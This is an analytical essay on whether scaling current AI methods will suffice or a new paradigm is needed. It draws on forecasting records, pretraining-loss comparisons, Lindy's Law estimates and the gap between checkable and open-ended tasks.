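People who expect current methods to succeed can point to how often others have been wrong about what AI would not do. Karnofsky (2025) recounts in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that until about a decade ago, it was easy to name things that most people could do and AI could not, such as identifying an object in a picture or transcribing speech. AI then matched people on the standard tests of these abilities, and it beat newer tests faster than their creators expected. The argument is that the limits people name today are probably temporary, as the earlier ones were.

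Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. The table gives some of the largest misses.

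| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
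| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two were higher than most people's. The researchers who made the 2054 estimate replied in December 2024, around the time of the AAAI survey. In July 2025, former Google head Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics. Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

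One of Todd's explanations is that people misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it roughly doubles the odds of success, from 1:49 to 1:24. A similar increase in the odds takes a score from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects two more points each time will underestimate later scores by more and more.

This record is a good reason to distrust claims that AI won't manage some well-defined task for decades. It is weaker evidence that no new paradigm is needed, because most of these forecasts were about when a result would come, not which method would produce it, and methods changed during the period. Most of the misses were also on tests with checkable answers. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

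### Learning what to look at

The writer Gwern makes a more theoretical case for current methods in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay whose examples mostly predate large language models. Gwern is replying to a proposal to keep AI safe by having it only answer questions, as a classifier does, and leaving all actions to people. Gwern argues that such a system would be less intelligent as well as less useful, because learning well depends on actions. A system can choose which part of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiment to run. If these choices are all actions, reinforcement learning can in principle improve them.

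A classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn little from another dog, so it should request cats. Choosing well can greatly reduce the number of examples or tests a learner needs. Suppose a machine part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a learner has to find that temperature to within one degree. It would probably need thousands of tests at random temperatures, but only ten if it always tested the middle of the remaining range, because each test halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024.

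Gwern also offers a short proof that the ability to act can't make a system perform worse. An agent can always choose just to answer, so it should do at least as well as a system that can only answer. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. In practice, when researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to identify an object by asking questions, the models often stopped too early.

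In the temperature example, the learner already knows that temperature is what matters and that there is a single cut-off, and each test gives a clear answer. AlphaGo had similar help, because people gave it the rules and a definition of winning. It began by predicting human moves, then chose its own experiments by playing against itself and exploring positions that appear in no human game. Gwern's argument is a strong reply to the claim that learning can't produce good questions, but it leaves open where the reward would come from when nobody can tell at the time whether a question was a good one.

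### What counts as scaling

Much of the dispute is about how to classify reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. ARC Prize (2025) considered them "on par with the invention of LLMs" and called them a new paradigm. Todd sees them as a continuation of the trend, and lists four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computing at the time of use, and better harnesses. Hassabis says that "scaling up" includes innovation. Sutskever says that companies have moved from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning, but he would hardly call the latter scaling, because the important question is whether they are using their computers productively.

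Recent figures show why both descriptions are tempting. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared models' capabilities with their pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better, and later reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. The table uses numbers from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

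| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. Supporters of a new paradigm can argue that better pretraining achieved less than a new way of training. Supporters of current methods can argue that o1 and o3 are still large neural networks that predict tokens, that they needed good pretraining first, and that companies then improved them by using more computing power in the new training stage. Both arguments fit the numbers. The two sides disagree about whether level 2 changes, such as reasoning models, belong to the old paradigm.

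Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

Kaplan goes further and says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including reinforcement learning, although a reply there points out that the most powerful models may have used more. Critics of scaling can cite Kaplan with some justification, but he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and 10^26 operations is still about a thousand times what GPT-3 needed in 2020.

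It may not be possible to divide the credit between better algorithms and greater scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. In his invented example, a new design is worth 1.1 times as much computing in a run of 10^20 operations, but 4 times as much in a run of 10^25. A company that adopts the design and moves from the small run to the large one increases its effective computing power 400,000-fold. The final system is the same whichever change comes first, but the algorithm seems to have contributed a factor of 1.1 if the company adopts it before scaling up, and a factor of 4 if it adopts it afterward.

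Forecasters have often obscured the question of whether scaling is enough by converting all progress into computing power. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast of AGI treated a better algorithm as a multiplier on the number of operations, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes. This makes it easy to draw a trend line, but it treats a discovery as equivalent to more hardware. The forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late, although it was right that computing power would drive progress.

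### How long a new paradigm would take

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a new paradigm. He is replying to people who say that language models can never become AGI and that AGI is therefore too distant to worry about.

His estimate uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If an advance has been the latest of its kind for t years, the chance that it remains so for at least x more is

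t / (t + x)

The formula follows from assuming that the fraction of the advance's total duration already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If L is the total duration, this fraction is t/L. The advance lasts more than x further years if L is greater than t + x, that is, if t/L is less than t/(t + x). The chance of that is t/(t + x).

The transformer dates from 2017, so t = 9. The chance of a comparable advance within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%, and the chance within nine years is 50%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, t = 16 and the chance reaches 25% after five years and four months.

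Old dates can't really test the formula. Alexander's list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer network of 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years into that gap, the formula would have given an even chance of a successor by 1985, but none came for another 25 years after that. In 2000, it would have given a 25% chance of a successor within 11 years, and someone using it would have been right to take that seriously. In a gap of any length, the 25% forecast comes true if it is made in the last quarter of the gap and fails if it is made earlier, so a forecast made at a random moment is right exactly a quarter of the time.

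The formula treats the present as a random moment, which could make its estimate too long or too short. Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI will increasingly do research itself. METR has since studied this at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, and AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. But in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder says METR concluded that AI still can't make the most important contributions to training on its own.

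On the other side, Sutskever complains that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so that every company now does the same thing. Alexander expects that the leading companies won't risk new paradigms while language models keep improving. He thinks they will try existing proposals if progress stops, but that will only work if somebody has developed a good one by then.

The answer also depends heavily on which advance we count from. If reasoning models were as important as language models, as ARC Prize believes, the latest advance is only two years old and there is a 25% chance of another within eight months. If AGI needs a change as large as the introduction of neural networks in the 1950s, the latest such change is about 70 years old and it takes more than 23 years to reach the same chance. So we can't use the formula to estimate the wait without knowing how large a change is needed,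 and the two sides disagree about that. The 25% is also the chance of any comparable advance, whether or not it supplies what is missing. If only half of such advances would supply it, the 25% falls to about 12%.

A new method would then need time to spread. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up and now have the computers. Sutskever likewise notes that the first transformer experiments used at most 64 chips. Patel objects that people widely adopted the transformer only after it had worked at increasingly large scales. This difficulty would be greater in Davidson's example, where a design worth only 1.1 times as much in a small trial would be easy to overlook.

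Alexander's 25% is therefore little more than a rough guess, but his main point doesn't depend on it. Someone who believes that language models lack something essential still needs a further argument to expect a long delay.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They think the evidence on whether AI could automate AI research is misleading, because most attempts to measure this use tasks with easily checked results. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

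Reinforcement learning could produce such a gap. In the simple version that Sutskever describes, a model takes thousands of steps towards a solution, a grader scores the result, and training uses that score to adjust every step. The model learns nothing from an attempt until the score arrives. Proof checkers and software tests produce such scores with little human effort. By contrast, the 2025 study that compared human and AI research ideas needed more than 4,300 hours of expert work to score 43 projects, so nobody could train a model on a million such scores.

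When scores are scarce, one option is to use a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going, as V does in temporal-difference learning. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, but thinks a model could learn the same things without it, only more slowly. The value function itself still needs results to learn from. Another option is to have an AI model grade the attempts, but the automated judge for freelance projects approved a lot of work that people rejected.

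At the end of 2025, ARC Prize similarly concluded that existing methods could reliably automate a task if the model already knew enough about the field and the task gave a verifiable feedback signal. By this account, a model should do very well in mathematics and software and less well at, say, writing an essay. In *AI #196*, from late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz covered the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and also judged AI to be remarkably bad at writing.

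The choice of training tasks could also make models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. Sutskever suspects that companies design these tasks with well-known benchmarks in mind because they want good scores at release. If so, the gap would appear even where answers are easy to check, and the remedy would be more varied training tasks, not a way to grade open-ended work.

The gap is difficult to measure because the tasks on one side of it are hard to score. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people can disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Even well-defined tests are becoming imprecise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

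The Remote Labor Index, which uses human judges to assess AI's work on freelance projects, offers some evidence against a growing gap between progress on tasks with checkable answers and progress on tasks that need human judgement. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, which multiplied the odds of success by about 27. On FrontierMath, where answers are checkable, the rise from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026 multiplied the odds by about 23 in about nine months. The comparison is crude because the tests are very different. Better harnesses also helped with the freelance projects, and their complete briefs made them less open-ended than the research that Kapoor and colleagues tested.

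Their results have limits too. The paper reporting the rejections dates from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out. Leading conferences also reject most papers by people, so a fair comparison would include human papers written in the same amount of time and hide who wrote each paper. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. The chasm will be closing if agents' papers start to pass blind review about as often as human ones, without someone first turning the research into a checkable task.

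Testing the explanation would take a more controlled experiment. Researchers could start with one pretrained model, give copies of it increasing amounts of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks only, and have experts blindly grade each copy's open-ended work. If that work improved almost as much as the scores on checkable tasks, a shortage of automatic graders could not be holding it back. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 come close to this setup, but OpenAI hasn't published the full list of tasks it trained them on.
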